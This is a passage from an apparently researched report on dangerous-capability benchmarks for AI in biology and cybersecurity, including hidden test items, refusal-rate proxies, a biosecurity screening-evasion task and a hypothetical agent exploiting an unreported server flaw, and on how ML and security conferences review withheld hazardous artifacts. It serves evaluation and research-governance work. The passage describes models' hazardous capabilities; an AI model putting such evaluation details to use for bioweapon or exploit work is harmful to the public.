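If both correlations are 0.7, which many researchers would call strong, the public score's correlation with the hazard could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1, so the two might be unrelated. If both correlations are 0.9, it is at least 0.62.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy on public questions is similar to its accuracy on hidden ones. They ran Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on WMDP's public biology questions and the 122 private ones, before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing would give 25%). The model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its public accuracy both times, and the team concluded that WMDP is a "reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

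Larger models tend to do better at everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across models of different sizes. The design avoids this problem by comparing one model before and after a change. But this leaves only two data points, and with 122 questions, each private score has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points either way. The team also reports that the unlearning method removed introductory virology too, so an elementary virology quiz might have passed the same test.

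ABC-Bench provides evidence in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on Fragment Design, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the robot task. Models did worst on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a published protocol, which forces an agent to devise its own method. Someone who saw only the other two tasks would have overestimated the models.

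Refusals complicate the comparison further. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, even though the prompt was written to hide its purpose. Only GPT-5.4 ever refused the robot task. The hazardous original measures willingness to help as well as the skill that a harmless substitute measures, so evaluators have to separate the two. The easier tasks do lead to the right answer on the coarser question of whether the models beat the median human expert, since the paper reports that they did on all three tasks.

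SPIKE-Bench allows a similar check on refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, which developers could easily publish as a substitute. Quan and colleagues measured this rate for 32 models, along with how often each model responded with a sequence that their software judged to be both a plausible protein and toxic. The correlation between the two was −0.05. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced such sequences about 24% of the time.

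The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced flagged sequences at most 1.1% of the time. But among the other 27, models that refused more also tended to produce more flagged sequences, apparently because they were more capable. Ranking those 27 by danger on the basis of their refusals would therefore have tended to reverse the order. The test of WMDP's proxy would be much more convincing if it covered a similar number of models.

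There is less evidence that the hidden score tracks hazard. Quan and colleagues call their own measure a computational proxy and note that a sequence can pass every filter even if the protein can't be made or has no effect in the body. The toxicity filter uses only the mix of amino acids (the units that make up a protein). Among models that produced flagged sequences at least 1% of the time, it classed a median of 95.3% of the extracted sequences as toxic, so it probably does little to distinguish between models.

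ABC-Bench has better evidence, but for a harmless task. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real laboratory robot in three experiments, with a human assistant passing error messages back to the model. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence. This success rate was higher than in simulation, so the simulated score seems to understate what the model can do in practice. The team has no such laboratory result for Screening Evasion, the task most directly relevant to misuse.

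### Epoch AI's comparison of biology benchmarks

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT as evidence that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons. They judged the VCT substantially more informative than the other two because it targets tacit knowledge that would be of practical use in making animal pathogens.

Ho and Berg found that WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, possibly because the WMDP team had designed them for unlearning research. They also criticized how LAB-Bench's questions were made. For the protocol questions, the writers inserted errors into public protocols for the model to find. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

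The VCT, which withholds all its questions, thus came out ahead of a test that publishes everything and one that publishes a part. The three teams had different aims, and three tests are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of design, so the comparison does not show that secrecy made the VCT better. Still, because the VCT's writers did not intend to publish it, they had more freedom to use knowledge that is hard to find online than people writing a public proxy have.

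By the time of the comparison, models scored near the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not on the VCT. Once models score that high, a public substitute stops tracking the hidden score, because models get nearly the same result on the substitute while their hidden scores can still differ. An easy format can make this happen sooner. Laurent and colleagues wrote LABBench2 to test similar skills with open-ended answers and more realistic materials, and accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The near-perfect scores on LAB-Bench therefore partly reflected its easier format.

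Epoch AI also concluded that low scores on these benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A model that scores low probably adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because the benchmarks omit much of what real laboratory work involves. Li and colleagues interpret their own test the same way. A proxy is therefore most useful for showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Authors can still use one to show this for small models and models that have gone through unlearning, but strong general models now score too high.

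### Does filtering remove the danger?

The main objection to public substitutes is that they leave out the items experts consider dangerous. If those items are the best measure of the danger, removing them weakens the test of the capabilities that matter most. Adding more safe questions doesn't fix this, since they only measure performance on safe material more precisely.

Private tests can have the same problem. The VCT does, because SecureBio left out the most hazardous virology. An evaluator with access to both the VCT and SecureBio's human pathogen test, as Reflection AI had, could publish the correlation between them across many models without revealing any questions. That would show whether scores on the milder test predict scores on the more sensitive one.

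Li and colleagues answer the objection partly with their 122-question comparison and partly by arguing that hazardous knowledge builds on the precursors WMDP covers, so a model without the precursors probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too. This argument is plausible for most of what a weapon-builder would need to know. It is less convincing for a model that has memorised one dangerous document without understanding the field, and it does not help interpret a high score. Li and colleagues also warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

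The WMDP paper also argues for a public proxy on practical grounds. Publishing a full set of hazardous questions would help attackers, while keeping tests private leaves most researchers unable to work on safeguards. This is a good reason to publish WMDP, and the benchmark gave unlearning researchers a shared target. But the argument does not show that the published questions measure the danger.

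ABC-Bench keeps the dangerous task in the test and withholds only its prompt. This answers the objection more directly because the score still covers that task, but readers have to trust a score they cannot reproduce. Reviewing individual requests, as for SPIKE-Bench, lets at least some outsiders check the results. It is less clear how well this protects against misuse, since the proteins come from a public database and the paper explains how the team turned them into prompts.

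Researchers who build a proxy test could also reduce the need for trust by reporting many models' scores on the hidden items, since total scores reveal very little about the items themselves. Li and colleagues had already applied their unlearning method to two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Reporting those models' scores on the hidden items, before and after unlearning, would have tripled the number of data points without revealing any of the 122 questions.

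## Ethics review and dual-use policies at machine learning venues

Several machine learning venues send some papers to a second set of reviewers, who look only at possible harm. These ethics reviewers deal mostly with the risk that authors will release too much, but their review also seems a natural place to judge a paper that withholds a hazardous test, since its authors usually give an ethical reason for withholding it.

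Ethics review at NeurIPS is advisory. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that only the main reviews are used to accept or reject papers. Ethics reviewers comment on risks under the conference's Code of Ethics and suggest mitigations for authors to add in revision. The organisers say the process is not disciplinary, although in rare cases the programme committee may reject a paper that has grossly violated the Code. In past cases, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

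### From impact statements to a code of ethics

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020. The programme chairs asked authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, and they set up a separate track for papers flagged on ethical grounds. Reviewers had little guidance, however. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that no public guidelines then existed on which practices or outcomes mattered ethically.

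The NeurIPS 2021 organisers published ethics guidelines and made a checklist compulsory. They based the checklist partly on an earlier reproducibility checklist and partly on other conferences' ethics questions (NeurIPS, 2021), so authors have since reported on reproducibility and harm in the same form. The 2021 version already suggested gated release of models as a way to limit harm.

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji called the code an initial version and argued that better research practice can often reduce harm. Their examples included improved transparency and "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets. These two aims are compatible for most papers but conflict when the dataset is a list of hazardous questions.

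### The 2026 procedure at NeurIPS

Ethics review starts when a reviewer or area chair flags a paper. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track allow a flag only if the work appears to raise an issue under the Code of Ethics and the reviewer lacks the confidence to judge how serious it is or to suggest a remedy. Reviewers who understand the problem and know how to fix it should explain this in their ordinary review. Ethics reviewers therefore receive the cases that reviewers are unsure about, which are not necessarily the most serious.

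The NeurIPS main track review form lists eight categories of major concern. A paper on dangerous capabilities would most likely fall under "safety and security". The organisers tell reviewers that a flag means the concern would justify rejection if correct, and ask them not to lower their score as well before the ethics review. Some concerns are too clear to need ethics review, and the organisers give the example of a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The programme committee then decides whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper, so a paper on the VCT that ignored misuse might never reach an ethics reviewer.

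Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. In 2026 the main ethics review period ran from 6 to 20 July, and authors saw their reviews on 22 July. Emergency ethics reviews could follow until 13 August, but authors in the Evaluations and Datasets track could discuss their paper with reviewers only until 3 August. A late ethics review might therefore have reached them after that discussion closed, despite the handbook's promise of a chance to respond.

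A paper's reviewers, area chair and authors can read its ethics review, which is anonymous. NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that were flagged for ethics review, and authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish the review. Readers of an accepted paper with a hidden test therefore cannot normally tell whether an ethics reviewer considered the decision to hide the test.

An ethics reviewer cannot block acceptance. According to the 2026 handbook, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) instead gave such decisions exclusively to the area chairs. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publication and revoke its publication status.

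Ethics reviewers may lack expertise in hazardous topics. NeurIPS recruits them through a self-nomination form, and its call does not list a background in biosecurity or computer security as a requirement. An ethics reviewer may therefore know no more virology than the reviewer who asked for help. According to the handbook, ethics reviewers effectively join the committee for the paper, so flagging a paper probably also gives more people access to any test items the authors have uploaded.

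### Too much release or too little

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has one sentence on risky releases: models with a high risk of misuse or dual use "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use ...". In item 11 of the paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors whether they have "safeguards in place for responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse". The organisers recognise that providing effective safeguards is difficult and ask only for a good-faith effort.

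Both texts are about material that authors release. In its guidance on item 11, NeurIPS mentions datasets only when they are scraped from the internet, and its specific concern is unsafe images. Authors who release neither a model nor a test can reasonably answer "not applicable".

The child-safety example in the Evaluations and Datasets guidelines is much closer to a dangerous-capability test. In that example, the dataset seems to lack suitable access controls, and the reviewer does not know the field's practices well enough to help the authors fix this. NeurIPS tells the reviewer to flag the paper, which is sensible because poorly controlled access could cause harm and a specialist could suggest better controls.

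Suppose instead that the authors had refused to release any of the same dataset, and the reviewer suspected that a gate would have been enough. NeurIPS gives no example of this kind, and under the track's data rules the reviewer would take the question to the area chair, who is usually a generalist. Deciding whether secrecy is necessary takes the same knowledge of child safety as deciding whether a gate is strong enough, but the reviewer can get expert help only when the authors share too much.

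The instructions to ethics reviewers also give them good reason to approve of withholding a test. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) lists the matters to address as whether the flagged concerns are valid, whether the primary reviewers missed any, whether the authors' mitigations are sufficient, and what else the authors could do. Withholding a test is a very thorough mitigation, and nothing on this list prompts an ethics reviewer to ask what the reader loses by it.

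The Code's provisions on reproducibility and representative evaluation could both support a challenge to secrecy. A reviewer could in principle flag a paper for falling short on reproducibility, but none of the eight categories on the review form covers it. For representative evaluation, NeurIPS expects authors to assess how well their datasets represent the intended population and to support broad claims with evidence. The form has a category for data quality and representativeness, which a reviewer could use to ask whether a safe public substitute represents the hidden test, although the organisers probably had datasets about people in mind.

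Ethics advice can also conflict with the Evaluations and Datasets track's rule that data are final at submission. If an ethics reviewer recommended in July that the authors delete the fifty most dangerous questions, deleting them could put the paper at risk of removal. If the reviewer instead recommended restricting access to the questions, the authors would need an access procedure already in place. NeurIPS does not explain how to reconcile the two sets of rules.

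### ACL Rolling Review, TMLR, ICML and ICLR

ACL Rolling Review separates ethics from scientific quality most explicitly. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* state that an ethics review "is not a scientific review" and that the reviewer need not comment on experimental design. The reviewer looks for a substantial ethical issue, defined as an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of language research. The dual-use examples are failing to consider how applications of the work might cause harm and failing to discuss ways to reduce it.

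One of the sample reviews in those guidelines concerns a system that could reveal that someone is LGBTQIA. The ethics reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. This may well be the right advice, but if the authors follow it, nobody else can reproduce their work, and technical reviewers would have reason to give the paper a low reproducibility score on the 2025 review form.

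Many sensitive datasets never reach ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, warn reviewers not to assume that every dataset on a sensitive topic needs ethics review, even if it has dual-use potential. They consider review more appropriate when the work involves marginalised communities or exposes annotators to traumatic content. Neither condition applies when a virologist writes questions about her own laboratory work. Papers in high-stakes fields do not automatically need review either, provided the authors followed the regulations, took precautions and described both.

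ACL Rolling Review also asks ethics reviewers not to rely on national laws, because authors come from many countries. Its ethics reviewers would therefore largely leave aside export controls, on which the WMDP team consulted lawyers. The NeurIPS Code, by contrast, expects authors to be aware of the legal requirements in their region.

TMLR adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS and has its ordinary reviewers assess broader-impact concerns, mainly to give authors feedback. The journal rejects papers on ethical grounds only rarely. It expects a paper on a new attack to include defences, as is standard in computer security. It also advises authors to replace a harmful application that is incidental to the paper, for instance by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, reviewers should weigh its scientific and ethical merits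 against the potential harm.

Whether a public substitute for hazardous data is acceptable depends partly on whether the hazard is incidental to the paper's subject. A paper on a new unlearning method can demonstrate it on harmless knowledge, but a paper claiming that a model can troubleshoot dangerous virology can't support that claim with tests on a harmless topic. TMLR acknowledges such cases but does not discuss withholding part of the evidence as a compromise.

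ICML (2024) also based its paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and told reviewers to factor them into their evaluations. Authors had to consider whether they had discussed negative societal impacts. The 2026 request for a rationale, described earlier, comes closer to covering a decision to withhold data. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, but ICLR publishes every submission, so an ethics reviewer's advice to remove a hazardous prompt may come too late.

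The table covers the texts with enough detail to compare.

| Text | Is too much released? | Is withholding justified? | Do the results stand without the withheld material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Covered for models and sensitive data | Not covered | Covered indirectly, through reproducibility |
| NeurIPS checklist, item 11 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| NeurIPS instructions to ethics reviewers, 2024 | Covered, through mitigations | Not covered | Not covered |
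| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets reviewing guidelines, 2026 | A question for ethics reviewers | A question for ordinary reviewers and area chairs | A question for ordinary reviewers |
| ACL Rolling Review ethics guidelines | Covered | Not covered | Excluded as a scientific matter |
| TMLR ethics guidelines | Covered | Partly, since authors must explain risky decisions | Not covered |

Dividing the work between ethics and technical reviewers is defensible, since ethics reviewers are not there to check experiments. It works badly only when a paper withholds evidence for ethical reasons. Ethics reviewers then judge the risk without considering the evidence, and technical reviewers have little guidance on the risk when they assess the evidence.

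### The 2023 dual-use checklist for language research

*Thorny Roses* (2023) proposed a short checklist that conferences could add to their existing ones. The paper defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artifacts developed without harmful intent. This is narrower than the usual sense because it excludes accidental harm and work whose main purpose is harmful. The VCT fits the definition well, since SecureBio built it to measure risk and the worry is that someone else would use its answers to troubleshoot a dangerous experiment.

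The checklist has eight questions:

- C1 asks whether the authors stated the intended use of what they made.
- C2 to C5 ask whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress groups in society, or to manipulate people.
- C6 asks whether the authors drew on institutional or other resources to limit misuse.
- C7 asks whether their institution gave them ethics training that covered misuse.
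- C8 asks whether an institutional ethics board reviewed the artifacts for dual use and approved them.

C8 is the most relevant question for a hazardous test, because it would show whether anyone outside the research team had examined the risk before submission. But authors could answer all eight questions without mentioning that they had withheld anything. The list also has no question about crime, because its creators considered the topic too broad and thought the other questions could cover it. Authors would have to address the risk of a lone attacker under the general question about harm to groups.

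The questions came from a survey of language researchers and practitioners between April and June 2022. Of the respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Respondents rated research on datasets and evaluation at 3.1 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, compared with 4.3 for applications. The lower rating may reflect the survey's date, before ChatGPT appeared and before tests like the Virology Capabilities Test existed. Most respondents lived in Europe or North America, and people already interested in the topic of misuse were probably more likely to reply.

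### Flags, decisions and effects

The best evidence on whether reviewers agree about what to flag comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent a set of papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. For the other 39 flagged papers, ethics review depended on which committee the paper got. The experiment predates the Code of Ethics and the current conditions for flagging, which may have improved agreement. But the current rule adds a source of variation, because whether a reviewer should flag a paper now depends partly on her own expertise.

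Reviewers sometimes flag papers for ethics review by mistake. Alikhani and Prabhakaran found that a "huge majority" of flagged papers in ACL Rolling Review came without a real justification, though they do not give a count. Reviewers had left the field empty or entered something like "no ethical concerns". Others flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, which is not compulsory.

Rejections on ethical grounds are rare in the available figures. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, cite the organisers' account of NeurIPS 2021, which recorded several conditional acceptances and one rejection. They also cite a report that ICLR screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Outsiders can't easily produce similar counts for recent NeurIPS editions because the conference keeps its flags private.

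ICLR publishes all its reviews, so Nishi and colleagues could count the ethics flags. They found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, with the yearly count rising from 107 to 1,100. Growth in submissions may explain part of the rise. The total covers six categories of concern, so it does not show how many flags were about dangerous capabilities. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, but ICLR rejects most papers anyway, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a flag.

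The team then looked for later public versions of those 1,857 papers and found 446 resubmissions. They compared each with the original to see what the authors had done about the flagged concern.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly a change of wording or framing | 153 | 34.3% |
| Change to procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17.0% |

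Procedures include consent, oversight, access and release. An author who restricted access to a dataset would therefore count among the 76, but one who only added a paragraph about misuse would not. Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors change what they publish more readily than what they study. In the 25 review histories they read closely, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Authors could also drop a promise of gated access made during the discussion.

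The 83% figure probably overstates how often authors ignore good advice. If many flags are mistaken, as they seem to be at ACL Rolling Review, then leaving the research unchanged is sometimes the right response. The team also didn't compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so some of the 76 changes might have happened without a flag. But the study misses authors who abandoned a project because of an ethical objection, which would make ethics review look weaker than it is. The interviews add little because only three of the 25 invited authors took part.

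Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences hold an early ethics review before the full paper is due. Early review would suit hazardous tests better than the present timetable, because a team that has not yet written its questions can still plan for a public portion, arrange gated access or record how it will choose which items to withhold. NeurIPS ethics reviewers start work in July, two months after the data are final.

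## Security conferences and explained exceptions to sharing

Computer security researchers regularly publish work that an attacker could use, and their conferences have rules for papers that rest on such material. Two of the four leading conferences, USENIX Security and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), now require authors to share everything that reviewers need to evaluate the paper, or explain in writing why they cannot. The other two, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), encourage sharing but do not require it.

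Under the USENIX and CCS rule, authors who withhold a hazardous test have to persuade somebody that their reason is good. In the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, they have to fit the test into an exception written for something else.

### The USENIX Security procedure in 2026

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required two appendices of up to one page each and could desk-reject a paper that lacked either. In the first, "Open Science", authors listed every artifact needed to evaluate the paper's contribution and told reviewers how to access it. The artifacts had to be available through anonymous links at submission, and reviewers used them to judge the paper.

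Authors who could not share an artifact had to explain why in the same appendix. USENIX's examples of reasons were licensing restrictions, harm to study subjects, and preventing the hostile use of attack methods "before defenses are deployed". The last is a hazard exception, which the machine learning venues' release rules lack.

Authors used the second appendix, "Ethical Considerations", to identify everyone the research might affect, including the general public. They described the possible harms of doing the work and of publishing it, said which harms they had reduced and which remained, and justified their decisions to do the work and to publish it. USENIX reminded them that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. It asked reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, so the same reviewers judged both the evidence and the argument about danger. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling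 Review give those two jobs to different reviewers.

After acceptance, a separate Artifact Evaluation Committee checked the artifacts. In the second of the year's two review cycles, authors submitted papers by 5 February 2026, heard the decision on 14 May, and then had a week to submit their artifacts. In its Call for Artifacts, USENIX told the committee to verify that everything the authors had promised was permanently public and matched what reviewers had seen. A record on Zenodo, a research repository, counted as permanent, but a GitHub page did not. USENIX withdrew its acceptance of papers that failed.

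USENIX let authors put sensitive artifacts in a restricted Zenodo record, where they controlled access. They had to put everything else in a public record, and they would lose their acceptance if they restricted harmless material. Unlike NeurIPS, USENIX did not require access to the restricted material to be fast or open to a large section of the public.

### Who judges the reason

Two official USENIX texts appear to conflict on what happens to a paper that does not share its artifacts. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* mentions no exception: failing to share artifacts publicly and permanently leads to "immediate rejection", even after conditional acceptance. Under the Call for Artifacts, USENIX rejects such papers only if they lack "a satisfactory reason", and still expects authors to publish what they can share.

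The more detailed procedure in USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* resolves most of the conflict. Reviewers consider the authors' justification for withholding an artifact. If they find it insufficient, the authors must submit the artifact or the paper will not be published. The stricter text is best read as a summary of the default for authors without an accepted reason, because a literal reading would make the explanation in the Open Science appendix pointless.

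The reviewers therefore decide whether a reason is good enough, and the Artifact Evaluation Committee mainly checks that authors deliver what they promised. The test is vague. USENIX asks in different places for a convincing, satisfactory or sufficient reason, and gives zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws with no fix yet) as an example of an ethical concern. It does not tell reviewers how severe the danger must be, how long it must last, or whether a redacted version would have been enough. Two groups of reviewers could easily reach different decisions about the same exploit. Authors who are unsure can ask the chairs in advance.

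A reviewer may agree that an exploit is too dangerous to share and still not know whether it works. USENIX does not explain how much reviewers should discount a claim when they have agreed not to see its evidence. It does require authors to explain unavailable artifacts in the published paper, so readers at least learn what is missing.

### Confidential access in the 2027 call

The 2026 rules were awkward for authors who would show reviewers a dangerous artifact but not publish it. Acceptance depended on any artifact provided at submission remaining publicly available, so an author who uploaded an exploit for reviewers seemed to be committing to release it. Authors could avoid this by using the restricted Zenodo record, but only after acceptance.

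In its preliminary call for the 2027 symposium, USENIX separates sharing artifacts with reviewers from releasing them publicly. Authors should submit their artifacts "if at all possible" and note in the Open Science appendix which ones they will not make public. USENIX makes public release a condition of acceptance only for artifacts that can be public. Only the programme committee members assigned to the paper may access the submitted artifacts, and they must keep them as confidential as the manuscript.

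USENIX now also gives different reasons for withholding an artifact from the public and from reviewers. It lists licensing, "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects as reasons to keep an artifact from the public. Its examples for reviewers are non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints. These don't include hazard, so an author would find it harder than in 2026 to justify hiding a dangerous test item from reviewers.

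To protect reviewers' anonymity, USENIX also forbids links that track who opens them. If a hazardous file leaked, its authors would have no record of who had opened it. The Ethical Considerations appendix is no longer required in 2027, but USENIX strongly encourages it and may ask authors who omit it for more information.

### CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS

ACM CCS adopted an open science policy for its 2026 edition. In the submission template, it asks for the same kind of appendix as USENIX does and for an explicit justification of anything the authors cannot share. Its examples of reasons for not sharing include responsible disclosure and the risk of releasing attack methods prematurely. It also encourages authors to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that still let reviewers assess the methodology. Such artifacts would have the same limits for a hidden test as other sanitised substitutes.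 CCS requires an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and ACM SIGSAC tells authors in its *Call for Papers* to include one if they are in doubt.

For 2027, IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to provide an anonymous artifact repository, but does not require them to justify leaving it out. Withheld evidence can still count against a paper. IEEE S&P publishes a short review summary with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for acceptance and its remaining concerns, and authors may publish a reply. If reviewers doubted a result because they could not see the test, readers could find that doubt in the paper.

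NDSS strongly encourages authors to make the artifacts from their accepted papers open and to submit them for evaluation. NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* describes submission as optional for 2027, so an author with a hazardous test can choose not to take part.

### What an artifact badge certifies

Many computing conferences put badges on papers whose artifacts have passed a check. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sponsors CCS, has three families of badge, and a paper can earn any combination of them. sysartifacts' *Badges* gives definitions from version 1.1 of ACM's policy:

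- "Artifacts Available" means that the material is in a public archive.
- "Artifacts Evaluated – Functional" means that the material is documented, consistent, complete and usable.
- "Results Reproduced" means that people other than the authors obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts.

Authors do not have to publish an artifact to have it evaluated. ACM stated this in an older version of its *Artifact Review and Badging* policy, and FSE, a software engineering conference, repeats it in guidelines that link to the current version. Authors can therefore show that outsiders have examined their artifacts even if the public cannot see them.

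USENIX also lets authors who cannot release an artifact ask its committee to check that the artifact works and reproduces the results. At least two evaluators examine each submission, and they must keep it confidential and retain no part of it afterwards. For an AI evaluation, this could mean two outsiders running the hidden test on a model and comparing the score with the one in the paper.

That would be a real but limited check. The evaluators would learn whether the test produces the reported score, but rerunning it would not reveal a wrong answer key, which would produce the same wrong score every time. USENIX also does not describe any security vetting of evaluators, so the arrangement relies on their discretion.

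IEEE S&P is less flexible and expects every artifact it evaluates to become public afterwards. Its evaluation committee accepts delayed release, for example of exploits under embargo, but the conference "will not support evaluation of proprietary artifacts that will never be publicly released". It had the same rule in 2026.

### Research ethics committees

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined how the four conferences handle ethics. They coded 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from programme chairs and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. They also searched papers published between 2000 and 2024 for ethics-related terms. The share of papers containing such terms had risen to 22.3% across the four conferences by 2024, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The search only counted words,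 and part of the rise may come from growth in fields such as research with human participants.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked the change partly to a paper IEEE S&P accepted in 2021, whose authors had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux operating system without the project's consent. The procedure usually starts when a reviewer flags a paper. One or two committee members then read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the programme chairs make the final decision. The procedure resembles ethics review at NeurIPS and likewise depends on reviewers noticing a problem.

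| Conference | Sharing rule | Who examines ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Share at submission or justify | Ethics committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Share at submission or justify | Track chairs, within their own fields |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Ethics committee |
| NDSS 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Ethics committee (as of early 2026) |

Interviewees valued the committees but criticised their inconsistency and lack of transparency. One had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading conference and accepted at another. Interviewees disagreed about the compulsory ethics section that USENIX introduced in 2025. More than half said that ethics sections helped them to reflect on their research, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. Hantke and colleagues also report that USENIX rejected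 over 20% of submissions in the first cycle under the 2025 rule, mainly for missing ethics sections. Reviewers still have to judge whether authors mean what they write about harm in a compulsory section.

Bringing outside ethics experts into the committees was one of the two most popular reforms, averaging 4.6 on a five-point scale. However, the interviewers had told participants to ignore feasibility, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to take part. Two interviewees said that USENIX had already paired philosophers with technical members in 2025. The same arrangement could pair a security researcher with a biosecurity specialist.

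Hantke and colleagues build on *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, a CCS 2025 paper in which Ramulu and colleagues analysed the ethics discussions in papers published in 2024 and separately interviewed researchers. According to Hantke and colleagues' summary, researchers often rely on instinct, earlier papers and personal experience, and find it hard to identify who their work might affect. Reviewers come from the same community, so they may well use the same instincts when deciding whether a reason for withholding is satisfactory.

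### An AI evaluation with an unpatched flaw

Suppose a team tests whether AI agents can break into servers and plans to submit the paper to the second cycle of USENIX Security 2026. The test has 40 tasks. In 39 of them, the agent attacks old software with known flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In the last one, it attacks the current version of a popular file server. In December 2025, one model finds an unreported flaw in that server and writes a working exploit. It also solves 30 of the other 39. In the paper, the team reports a score of 31 out of 40 and claims that the model can find new flaws in real software.

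The team should tell the server's developers at once. USENIX expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, because an attacker might find it independently. If the team waited until after submission without a convincing ethical argument for the delay, reviewers could reject the paper for that alone.

On 5 February, the team submits the 39 ordinary tasks, the scoring code and the agent software. It lists the exploit, the server configuration and the transcript of the attack as withheld until the developers release a fix. It states in the ethics appendix whom it told and what happened. If the team preferred to keep all 40 tasks private to prevent contamination, it would have to convince the reviewers, because USENIX does not list preventing contamination among its examples of a good reason.

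Reviewers can check most of the score. If they run the 39 tasks and confirm 30 successes, the total must be 30 or 31 out of 40 (75% or 77.5%), depending on the hidden task. But the claim about finding new flaws depends entirely on that task. Reviewers could reasonably ask for a redacted transcript or the developers' reply with identifying details removed.

If the paper is accepted and the developers release a fix in early May, the team can publish the last task with the rest by 21 May. If the fix is not due until July, the team can put the exploit in a restricted record. It can also ask USENIX to hold back the paper until 12 August, the first day of the symposium. Meanwhile, it can submit the exploit to the Artifact Evaluation Committee by 18 June, flagging it as destructive so that the evaluators take precautions. Two outsiders could then confirm that the attack works before the public sees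 it.

At IEEE S&P, the team would have to inform the developers by the rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs allowed more time in exceptional circumstances. The team's exploit would qualify for evaluation because they intend to release it eventually.

### Hazards that no patch removes

The procedure suits the file server because a patch will remove most of the danger. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Kelechi Kalu, who co-wrote a guide to ethics analysis for security researchers, advises teams to align disclosure with the availability of patches. A virologist who has written a question about how to fix a failed experiment has no patch to wait for, and the answer will be about as useful to an attacker in ten years as it is today.

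A purely biological test would probably be out of scope at USENIX Security, which desk-rejects papers without a clear application to computer security. But a machine learning venue could borrow much of the procedure. Researchers can list what they withhold from a biological test, justify withholding each item and publish the harmless remainder. Reviewers can assess the justifications without knowing when the hazard will end, if they can consult someone who understands the biology.

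Confidential access carries over less well. An exploit leaked by a reviewer does most of its damage before users install the fix, but a leaked laboratory method stays dangerous, so each additional reader needs a stronger justification. Early disclosure also has less benefit. Telling the file server's developers about the flaw protects its users, while telling another person the answer to a virology question usually protects nobody.

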